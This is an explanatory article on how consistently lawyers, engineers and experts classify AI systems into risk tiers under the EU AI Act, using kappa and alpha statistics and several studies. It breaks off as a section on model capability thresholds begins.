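# Inter-rater reliability of AI risk classifications and why it matters for regulation

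## What risk tiers are and how agreement between raters is measured

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who judge the same cases independently give them the same classification. Doctors have long measured it for diagnoses, and social scientists for the coding of interviews and news articles. It matters for artificial intelligence because laws and company safety policies now define risk tiers for AI systems and models, and each tier carries a fixed set of duties. The rater who assigns the tier may be a company lawyer, an engineer, an official or a language model. When two competent raters put the same system in different tiers, the legal duties that apply to it depend on which of them classified it.

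The best-known scheme of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* divide AI systems under the Act into four categories. Practices with an unacceptable risk, such as certain kinds of social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must run a risk management system, keep logs, manage data quality, arrange for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. A provider is a company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure requirements. All other systems are minimal risk and carry no obligations. An estimate from the time of the Commission's proposal placed 85% of AI systems in this last category.

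The tiers are meant to make the rules proportionate. Legislators wanted the rules to follow "the intensity and scope of the risks", a phrase from the Act's preamble reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 26*. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the legal scholar Gil Gasiola explains that this Act relies so heavily on tiers because its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a lot of harmless software. Uniform burdens would therefore be excessive, so classification has to limit which systems carry the heavier duties. For a system near the high-risk threshold, that one decision determines whether it carries the whole set of high-risk duties or very few.

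### From a piece of software to a tier

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a recruiter. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first step is to establish whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. The Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that learned its ranking from past hires clearly qualifies. An expert system that reasons from handwritten rules can also qualify. A program that only adds up points for years of experience is harder to classify.

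The Act's scope excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so the ranking software has no tier while it is a prototype in the company's own lab. The exclusion appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Once the product is for sale, the rater checks it against the banned practices in Article 5. One of these is detecting employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the rater would classify a version with that function as banned and stop there. Other bans depend on adjectives that two raters can read differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added prohibitions on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They have applied since 2 December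 2026. Where such output is not the system's intended purpose, selling the system is banned only if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

An AI system that Article 5 does not prohibit is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that EU product-safety law covers, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Lifts and medical devices are typical products of this kind, but recruitment software is not.

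The European Union rewrote its definition of "safety component" in 2026 because, according to the new regulation's recitals, the old wording lacked "the necessary clarity" for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. A component now has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control do not count as safety components. But a system does count, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety, so raters still have to predict what would happen if it failed.

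The other way to become high-risk is through Annex III, under Article 6(2). Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reprints the amended text, lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, some with exceptions. The entry for credit scoring, for example, excludes the detection of financial fraud. The employment area includes systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates, which covers the ranking software.

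That does not quite settle it, because of the Article 6(3) filter. An Annex III system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exception covers systems that meet at least one of four conditions:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed;
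- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

A system that profiles people, which roughly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, is always high-risk and cannot use the filter. The ranking software almost certainly does this. A product that only converts CVs to a common layout looks like it performs a narrow procedural task, so it is probably not high-risk. A product that highlights the passages of each CV that a recruiter might want to read is a borderline case, because two lawyers could disagree about it without either making an evident mistake. One might see it as preparation for a human's assessment, while the other might think it directs the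 recruiter's attention and so materially influences who gets an interview.

Finally, Article 50 sets transparency duties. Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. These duties apply "regardless of risk class" (Eduverse, *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). For example, a recruitment chatbot that evaluates applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know that they are talking to a machine.

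This last step does not fit the four-level pyramid that the Commission has used to explain the Act. Gil Gasiola argues that transparency is not a level, since its duties apply alongside the others, and that the pyramid omits a level made up of Annex III systems that the filter exempts from high-risk status, which have a small set of rules of their own. Both points affect how to measure agreement. If raters must choose one of four levels for the recruitment chatbot, one may answer "high" and another "transparency" although they agree on every duty it carries. If they are asked only whether a system is high-risk, two raters may both answer "no", one because Annex III does not cover the system and the other because the filter exempts it. A study would count that as agreement, even though the provider's paperwork would depend on which rater was right.

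### Who does the classifying, and from what date

Providers normally classify their own systems. They also supply much of the evidence, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that concludes its Annex III system is not high-risk must document the assessment before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the document. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to document. The procedure does not require a second, independent classification, so if another competent lawyer would have chosen a different tier, nobody finds out unless an authority asks.

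The requirements for high-risk AI systems are not yet in force. Those for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. It cited delays to technical standards and national authorities, and added that timely guidance would reduce "the risk of divergent interpretation". The guidance on Article 6 was due by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft that May. Any measurement of agreement so far therefore comes from exercises and preparations, and there is no enforcement record to compare it with.

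### Thresholds for models

A second kind of tier applies to AI models and has little to do with intended purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, by their capabilities. A general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk when it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. Several developers of such models have also written safety policies that require stronger safeguards once somebody judges that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A rater of the recruitment software reads documents and interprets a statute, while a rater of a model interprets test results and estimates what the model could help a malicious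 person do. The statistics for comparing raters are the same in both cases.

### Agreement, correctness and doubt

High agreement does not show that a classification is valid, meaning correct, because raters can all make the same mistake. The 2026 amendment shows how this can happen. Under the 2024 text, an AI safety component was high-risk if it was part of a product that needed outside assessment for any reason. Article 6 now excludes products that need the assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. Ten lawyers working from an old copy of the Act would all wrongly classify a safety component in such a product as high-risk, despite their perfect agreement.

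Disagreement between raters does, however, limit how valid their classifications can be. If the only choices are "high-risk" and "not high-risk", and the law has one right answer for each system, then exactly one rater is wrong whenever two differ. Two lawyers who differ on 20 systems out of 100 have made at least 20 errors in their 200 classifications, so their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. It can be much lower, since they may both be wrong on some of the other 80 systems. This argument assumes that a right answer exists, but a borderline case such as the CV highlighter may not have one until an authority or a court decides it. Researchers measure reliability partly because they can compute agreement from the raters' answers alone, while measuring validity requires an answer key that in many cases does not exist yet.

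Disagreement between raters is also different from a single rater's doubt. Suppose two lawyers each think the CV highlighter is close to a coin toss. If one leans slightly towards "high-risk" and the other slightly away, the record shows a disagreement. If both lean the same way, it shows agreement and leaves out their doubt. Two lawyers who are certain of opposite answers produce the same record as the first pair, but they probably read the law differently, whereas the first pair may read it the same way and find it unclear. To tell these situations apart, a researcher has to ask for confidence as well as a tier, or give the same rater the same case again some weeks later. Gil Gasiola observes that a provider unsure of its tier must either comply with the stricter rules to be safe or risk breaking them, and it faces that choice even if nobody else classifies the system.

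### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same answer. But raters can agree by chance, and they will do so most of the time when nearly all cases belong to one category. For example, two people who each label 95% of systems "not high-risk" at random will agree on about 90% of them.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

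κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each category as often as they actually did. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

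An invented example shows what the correction does. Two lawyers classify the same 100 systems.

| | Lawyer B: high-risk | Lawyer B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A: high-risk** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Lawyer A: not high-risk** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two lawyers agree on 10 high-risk systems and 70 others out of 100, so raw agreement is 80%. Each lawyer calls 20% of systems high-risk. By chance, both would say "high-risk" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of systems and "not high-risk" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means the lawyers achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance.

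It also helps to look only at the 30 systems that at least one of the two lawyers calls high-risk. Both lawyers call just 10 of them high-risk. For the other 20, or two-thirds, whether the provider has to meet the high-risk duties depends on which lawyer classifies the system.

A kappa estimated from 100 cases is also imprecise. By Cohen's simple approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, so a study of this size could barely distinguish poor raters from decent ones. Many published exercises use far fewer cases.

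### What happens when the high-risk tier is rare

If the two lawyers instead agree that 90 systems are not high-risk and split on the other 10, with each calling five of them high-risk, raw agreement rises to 90%. Each lawyer now calls 5% of systems high-risk, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, slightly above their actual agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Raw agreement is higher than in the first example, but it is no better than chance. Kappa is the better guide here because the lawyers did not agree on a single high-risk system.

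Statisticians have nonetheless called the pattern a paradox, because kappa can fall even when the raters are just as accurate and agree just as often. If two lawyers each classify 90% of high-risk systems correctly and 90% of the rest correctly, and make their errors independently, they will agree on 82% of systems whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the systems are high-risk, but 0.25 if one in twenty is.

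The lower kappa is only partly an artefact. When half the systems are high-risk, these lawyers agree on 69% of the systems that either of them calls high-risk. When one in twenty is, they agree on 22%, because false alarms among the many harmless systems outnumber the real cases. A "high-risk" label is therefore less reliable in the second market, and kappa reflects that. But a kappa measured on one mix of cases can mislead when applied to another. Researchers often fill a test with difficult systems, or with equal numbers from each tier, whereas the old estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements implies that high-risk systems are a small minority of the market. A kappa from a balanced test will tend to overstate how well raters would agree on an ordinary company's inventory, while one from a test made up only of hard cases can understate it. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret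 without the full table of ratings, or at least the share of cases in each tier.

### More raters and more tiers

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. They first calculate the share of all possible pairs of raters that agree on each case. If three of five raters call a system high-risk and two do not, there are ten pairs, of which three agree on "high-risk" and one on "not high-risk", so agreement on that system is 40%. The average over all systems replaces Pₒ. For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled everyone's answers and used the overall share of each category, so the measure does not depend on which individuals rated which system. It requires the same number of ratings for every case, which is awkward when experts skip questions. It also treats every disagreement alike, so a split between "prohibited"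 and "minimal risk" counts the same as a split between "high-risk" and "minimal risk".

Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for the analysis of texts, removes both limits. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if their answers were paired at random. Alpha works for any number of raters, allows missing data, and lets the researcher set the distance between categories. With unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1, but with ordered ones, a mismatch between distant tiers counts for more than one between neighbours. For the two lawyers in the table, alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as kappa, because the case is simple. The measures differ more when there are several tiers or when some raters use a label far more often than others.

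The ordered version of the statistic suits capability thresholds, which are usually ranked, better than it suits the AI Act. The Act's prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk categories can be ranked, but its transparency duties have no fixed place in that ranking. A researcher who assigns them one makes the statistic depend on a contestable reading of the law.

Krippendorff's usual advice is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. The lawyers disagreed on 20 of the 100 systems. If each still rated 20 systems high-risk, they could disagree on at most ten to reach 0.667 and at most six to reach 0.8.

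These cut-offs are conventions, and others are more lenient. On the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, which is still commonly used for kappa, the lawyers' 0.375 would count as "fair". Krippendorff himself held that the standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. His thresholds grew out of research on texts, where unreliable coding leads to a bad finding in a journal. A wrong tier under the AI Act can deny job applicants the protections the law was meant to give them, or make a small firm pay for a conformity assessment it never needed. Nobody has worked out how high alpha should be given those consequences.

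## How far raters disagree about risk classes under the EU AI Act

An often quoted figure is that 40% of companies' AI systems are hard to place in the AI Act's risk classes. It comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), published by appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI. appliedAI's staff classified 106 systems from a public library of business uses. For each system, they asked whether it met the draft Act's definition of an AI system, whether the Act applied to it, whether the Act would prohibit it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and they thought one might be prohibited. They could not decide whether the other 42 (40%) were high-risk or low-risk.

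The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission assumed 5% to 15% when it proposed the Act. Uncertainty about the classification varied widely across business functions.

| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Possibly prohibited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
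| Production and manufacturing | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| **All** | **19** | **42** | **44** | **1** | **106** |

In human resources and marketing, appliedAI could classify almost every system. Annex III names recruitment and the evaluation of staff, so nine of the ten HR systems were clearly high-risk, while nothing in the draft came close to covering most marketing tools. The unclear cases were concentrated in functions where a system might or might not fall under a loosely defined term such as "critical infrastructure" or "safety component". The 40% unclear rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of systems.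 It would have been 8% in a sample of only the HR and marketing systems.

### Doubt in one organisation

Only one organisation, appliedAI, did the rating, so the 40% does not measure disagreement between raters. appliedAI also worked before the law was finished, using the Commission's proposal of April 2021, amendments proposed in Parliament in April 2022 and the Council's position of November 2022. Its classifications do not account for the Article 6(3) filter, which legislators added later. The filter may have settled some of the 42 cases, but it also gave raters new conditions to disagree about.

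How much disagreement the 42 unclear systems would cause depends on how raters resolve their doubt. Suppose that two raters accept appliedAI's answers for the 64 systems it could place and must choose a class for each of the other 42. If both choose "high-risk" whenever they are in doubt, they agree on everything, and Cohen's kappa is 1. If each of them tosses a coin, they will agree on about 85 of the 106 systems, and kappa will be about 0.58. If one is always cautious and the other always lenient, they agree on 64 systems, and kappa falls to 0.28. (These figures count the possibly prohibited system as high-risk.)

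A split between cautious and lenient raters is plausible. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could end up in the lower class. If both expectations were right, a company lawyer and an official would have classified most of the 42 unclear systems differently. However, nobody had both of them classify the systems. appliedAI invited the institutions to classify the unclear cases, and the first question on its list was "Do different people agree with each other?"

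The appliedAI Institute for Europe, the initiative's non-profit subsidiary, later published the *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which contains 641 systems. appliedAI classified the original 106 before March 2023, and a team at the University of Kaiserslautern classified another 535 before April 2023, using a public map of AI projects in Germany. Almost three in ten of the 641 are high-risk and about one in ten are unclear. Both teams had their work reviewed, but each system has one final label from one team, so the database cannot show how often the two teams would have agreed.

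The data contain a hint that the two groups of raters used "unclear" differently. If the first batch kept its 42 unclear labels, only around 20 of the Kaiserslautern systems can be unclear, or about 4%, compared with 40% for appliedAI. The gap may come partly from the systems, since the database includes many medical devices, which existing product law covers, and partly from the raters, who may have differed on how much doubt justifies the label. Separating these causes would require a shared set of systems. The institute also says that short descriptions caused some of the unclear results and that better ones might reduce them. In *Risky Business Safe Bets*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 startups, or 11%, which again shows how much the unclear share varies with the sample.

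Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, 2023) compiled the Kaiserslautern batch from AI products and projects on the German map in several rounds. They classified the systems under the Commission's original draft together with experts in computer science and law. They concluded that the Act would regulate about 30% of the systems and that the rest were low-risk. They also found that it was often unclear whether some provisions applied to a particular case, and called for more concrete wording.

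This was a joint exercise, and its main result is a share of systems, not a level of agreement. Because a lawyer and a computer scientist discussed the systems until they settled on a class, the published labels don't show whether they initially agreed. Hauer and colleagues released their raw data and categorisations, so another team could classify the same systems without looking at the labels and calculate kappa. That study would be inexpensive and would cover many more systems than any of the panels below.

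### The Delft experiment

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured disagreement between raters most directly. In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), they asked 16 people to sort AI systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Seven had a legal background and nine a technical one. All worked in AI-related fields, but only one of the technical participants already knew the Act.

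There were eight cases, each described in a sentence. The researchers called four of them obvious because the Act itself discusses them:

- a filter for unwanted email (minimal risk);
- a system that recognises patients' emotions (high risk);
- remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable risk);
- a system that converses with people in place of a human (limited risk).

The four non-obvious cases came from publications that had described them as difficult. One is a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going for longer. The others are a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to help with their treatment, automatic speech transcription, and a tool that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending.

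In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), participants received the relevant articles and annexes by email beforehand and had time to reread them before they began. Each participant first classified four of the cases using only the text of the draft Act, then the other four with the help of a decision tree that the researchers had built. The tree has 20 questions, of which a user answers at most 12, and leads to one of the four classes. The researchers rotated the cases between participants, so eight people rated each case without the tree and eight others rated it with the tree.

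The results below show Krippendorff's alpha for each group. They show accuracy only for the obvious cases, because only those had an answer key. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages and the study design.

| | All 16 | Lawyers (7) | Technical (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, obvious cases, unaided | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Alpha, obvious cases, with tree | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
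| Alpha, non-obvious cases, unaided | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Alpha, non-obvious cases, with tree | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, obvious cases, unaided | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 61.1% (11 of 18) |
| Accuracy, obvious cases, with tree | 71.9% (23 of 32) | 78.6% (11 of 14) | 66.7% (12 of 18) |

None of these alpha values reaches Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, including the lawyers' 0.51 on cases that the researchers chose because the Act settles them. Raw agreement can also be calculated from the tables in Hanif (2023), *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the master's thesis behind the paper. Two people who rated the same obvious case chose the same class about 49% of the time unaided and about 59% of the time with the tree.

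However, a few different answers could change these figures considerably. Three of the eight people who classified the email filter unaided got it wrong. If one of them had answered correctly, alpha for the obvious cases would have been about 0.39 instead of 0.32. If two had, it would have been 0.46, which is higher than the result with the tree. The lawyers' 0.51 is based on only 14 answers, and the ranking of lawyers above engineers could easily change with another 16 people.

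Hanif and colleagues also write that the tree lets people without a legal background improve their accuracy "considerably", but the technical group went from 11 correct answers out of 18 to 12. Across all 16 participants, the gain was two correct answers out of 32, and according to the thesis, the sample is too small to expect statistical significance.

### Where the answers changed

Accuracy was higher overall with the tree, but it fell for the high-risk class, which matters most for the Act. Four of eight people correctly called the emotion-recognition system high-risk without the tree. Only three of eight did with it, and most of the others chose limited risk. The drop came from the technical participants, of whom three of four were right without the tree but only one of five with it, while the lawyers improved from one of four to two of three. These numbers are tiny, but Hanif singled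 out the labelling of high-risk cases as limited risk as a significant concern. Most of the overall improvement came from the conversational system, which four of eight people classified correctly without the tree and seven of eight with it.

The tree therefore made people agree more on the obvious cases but made them slightly worse at spotting the high-risk one. Alpha measures reliability but not validity, so a regulator who looked only at alpha would have judged the tree a success.

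The answer key is also somewhat questionable, because transparency duties can apply alongside high-risk duties. Under the adopted Act, both apply to emotion recognition, so someone who answered "limited risk" correctly identified the transparency duty but missed the stricter high-risk duties. That answer is marked wrong, just as "minimal risk" would be.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the statistics on the less obvious cases. Half of those who rated the truck system unaided called it an unacceptable risk because they thought it distorts human behaviour by pushing people to overwork. Others called it high-risk because they saw it as a tool that supports employees at work, and some rated it lower still. Most participants rated the tool that predicts reoffending "unacceptable", although the researchers expected "high-risk". Some lawyers argued that offenders are one of the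 vulnerable groups that Article 5 protects from exploitation, while others pointed out that the Act lists law enforcement uses as high-risk. One lawyer said the answer depended on whether the tool used biometric data, which the description did not specify.

Alpha does not distinguish between these disagreements, which have different causes. The lawyers who argued about vulnerable groups interpreted the same words differently, and a court could settle that. The lawyer who asked about biometric data needed a fact that a provider would know about its own product. One technical participant put speech transcription in the unacceptable class because they believed that all AI systems pose significant risks to people, and neither a clearer legal text nor a fuller description of the system would have changed that.

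### Why the tree made hard cases worse

With the tree, alpha on the non-obvious cases fell from 0.23 to 0.09. For example, most people who classified the social robot unaided called it high-risk, because they thought a system for autistic children needed more than a transparency notice but was too beneficial to ban. With the tree, most answers were either limited-risk, which requires only a transparency notice, or prohibited.

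The cause appears to be the first question, which asks whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values". People who answered yes went on to questions about prohibited practices, and many of them ended at "unacceptable" because the robot was involved with a vulnerable group. People who answered no skipped the high-risk questions and ended at "limited risk" because the robot interacts with humans. The participants may have differed only slightly about how harmful the robot was, even though some classifications would ban it and others would only require a notice to users.

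The first question is also far broader than anything in Article 5 or 6. One lawyer answered yes to it for the email filter, reasoning that any such filter could create a data protection risk, and then had to work through the remaining questions to reach "minimal risk". A tree that began with the specific uses in Annex III might have done better, so the experiment is better evidence about this tree than about decision trees in general. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes a later trial in industry, where practitioners used a web-based tool that implements the Act's classification rules.

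Several features of the design limit what can be inferred from the experiment about real classification. Every participant used the tree second, after four cases of practice, so learning may explain part of the difference. The rules were a draft, and the descriptions were one sentence long. Three of the lawyers each took between 57 and 89 seconds to classify all four of their unaided cases, so their answers reflect first impressions. A provider's legal team would normally have the technical documentation, colleagues to consult and more time. Two such teams might agree much more often, but they might also find more to disagree about, as the question about biometric data suggests.

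The paper, the thesis and the 2024 article all use data from the same 16 people. Nobody has published a replication under the adopted Act, although one would require little more than a few dozen lawyers for an afternoon.

### Two systems with real documentation

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026) is based on material closer to what a provider would use. The researchers tested TERE4AI, a tool in which a language model reads an AI system's documentation and proposes facts about the system, a fixed script derives the risk level from those facts, and the model then writes a list of requirements for that system. Five AI ethics experts checked the tool's output for two open-source systems and gave their own judgement of each system's risk level.

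The first system ranks CVs for hiring, and all five experts called it high-risk. The second marks out organs and other structures in medical scans and can also predict body statistics from them. TERE4AI classified it as high-risk under the rules on biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical features. Three experts also called it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell.

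The researchers had picked the medical system because the fact that decides its class is contestable, so the split is unsurprising. Two experts, including one who had answered "high-risk", commented that the documentation did not support the biometric rule on which the tool relied. That expert therefore agreed with the tool's classification but not with the rule behind it. A comparison of labels would count this as full agreement, even though the two classifications would differ if the provider changed the body-statistics feature.

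The unanimous result is also weak evidence of how lawyers would classify the product. None of the experts is a lawyer, and they saw the tool's output before they answered, which may have biased them towards its answer. Still, lawyers probably wouldn't disagree much about a product like this one, since appliedAI found the classification of nine of ten HR systems clear, using a different text and different raters.

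The study also illustrates the problem with skewed ratings. The experts checked 15 facts that the tool had proposed about the two systems, and 62 of their 72 answers were "yes, this is right". For every fact, a majority said yes. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.07), meaning agreement was no better than chance.

Because 86% of the answers were yes, two answers drawn at random would match about 76% of the time. The experts' answers on the same fact matched about 75% of the time, so they agreed no more often than chance. The ten "no" answers were scattered across the list. If all five experts had instead said no to the same two facts and yes to the rest, there would still have been 62 yes answers and ten noes, but alpha would have been 1.

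Alpha is low here because the experts' few objections were to different facts, even though they accepted nearly everything the tool proposed. The figure of 62 out of 72 is more useful for judging whether the facts are broadly right. Alpha matters more if the experts are supposed to find the wrong ones, and the low value is discouraging because one expert's objections did not help predict what another would object to.

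The risk levels show the same pattern. Eight of the ten readings were "high-risk", and alpha for the two systems would be about 0.07 if "could not tell" counts as a separate answer, or exactly 0 if it counts as missing. Two systems are too few to justify reporting a reliability coefficient. The counts of "high-risk" readings, five out of five for one system and three out of five for the other, are less misleading.

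The experts' scores for the quality of the generated requirements show the same pattern. Alpha for correctness was −0.13, although 91% of expert pairs gave scores on the same side of the line between good and poor. One reason is that one expert gave every requirement the top mark, while two others mostly gave the mark below it. A stable difference in generosity pushes alpha below zero even if nobody thinks any requirement is bad. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues excluded a sixth expert, who had returned only part of the workbook, from these calculations. They made that rule after the answers were in, but report that including this expert would change alpha by at most 0.03.

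### Sorting the Act's own requirements

The highest agreement in this literature, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, comes from a task in which raters classified legal requirements rather than AI systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these by whether they address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or require a document.

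Some of these judgements resemble those needed to classify AI systems. Article 9, for example, requires providers to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. This is a process that also involves documents, so the raters had to decide which was primary. Agreement was highest for documentation (0.73), which is easy to recognise in a legal text, and lowest for AI-specific risks (0.61), where raters have to think about how AI systems fail. Cohen's kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, so even in a group of four, agreement depended a good deal on which two raters were compared.

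The conditions favoured agreement much more than those in Delft. All four raters came from the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI engineering and research. They had a codebook with definitions and decision rules. Before classifying all 87 requirements, they practised on 21 of them, discussed their differences and revised the codebook until agreement passed 0.61. They had therefore already discussed about a quarter of the cases used to calculate the final kappa.

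A kappa of 0.69 is therefore closer to an upper limit on agreement in practice than to a forecast of it. Trained colleagues using a shared codebook to sort short, fixed passages of text barely passed Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. Lawyers at different companies who classify products from incomplete descriptions have none of these advantages, and they seem unlikely to agree more on systems near a boundary between risk classes. Schnitzer and colleagues add that agreement within such a uniform group does not show that its members applied the codebook correctly.

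### A competition with twelve teams

A competition at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland in July 2023 could have been a much better test of agreement, because twelve teams assessed the same four real AI applications under the draft Act. *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act* (Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues, 2024) comes from one of those teams, made up of computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists. Each provider gave a 30-minute presentation and then took questions from the teams for about 15 minutes. A jury of legal experts judged the teams' reports, and the winners received 100,000 euros.

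The twelve teams in the competition had a strong incentive to classify real products correctly and worked from the same evidence, so their ratings would give 66 pairs for each system. Scantamburlo and colleagues describe their own team's method and illustrate it with a delivery robot, which they classed as high-risk through the EU's law on machinery. Non-disclosure agreements with some of the providers limited what they could reveal. The competition did not need to measure agreement because the jury was looking for the best report, but the organisers hold the kind of data needed to measure it.

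Across these studies, raters agreed most on systems that the Act names and least on systems that a general term may or may not cover. This pattern is more believable than any single coefficient because it appears with different raters, texts and methods. It is still unknown how often raters would assign different classes to the systems in an ordinary company's inventory, because the Delft and TERE4AI studies deliberately used difficult cases and no panel has rated a random sample of systems under the adopted Act.

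The table lists what each study measured. Only the rows for Hanif, Siqueira de Cerqueira and Schnitzer compare independent raters.

| Study | Raters | Cases | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI | One organisation | 106 business systems | Share unclear | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Two teams, each with its own batch | 641 systems | Share unclear | About 10% |
| Hauer and colleagues | Experts in computer science and law, jointly | AI products and projects from a German map | Share regulated | About 30% |
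| Hanif and colleagues, unaided | 16 people, eight per case | 4 obvious cases | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 (lawyers 0.51) |
| | | 4 non-obvious cases | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 (lawyers 0.20) |
| Hanif and colleagues, with decision tree | The same 16, eight per case | 4 obvious cases | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 (lawyers 0.43) |
| | | 4 non-obvious cases | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 (lawyers 0.12) |
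| Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues | 5 AI ethics experts | Hiring tool | Count of readings | 5 high-risk |
| | | Medical image tool | Count of readings | 3 high-risk, 1 prohibited, 1 undecided |
| | | 15 facts about the two systems | Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 (62 of 72 answers "yes") |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | 4 AI engineers and researchers | 87 requirements of the Act | Fleiss' kappa | 0.69 |

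## How far experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Annex III of the AI Act gives raters a list of named uses, but a company judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold starts from a description of what a dangerous model could do, which no test measures directly. Few judgements of this kind have been published. They include one staff survey with full counts, two outside reviews, and a 2026 dispute in which Anthropic and three sets of outside readers took different positions on the same question.

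### From a sentence to a safeguard

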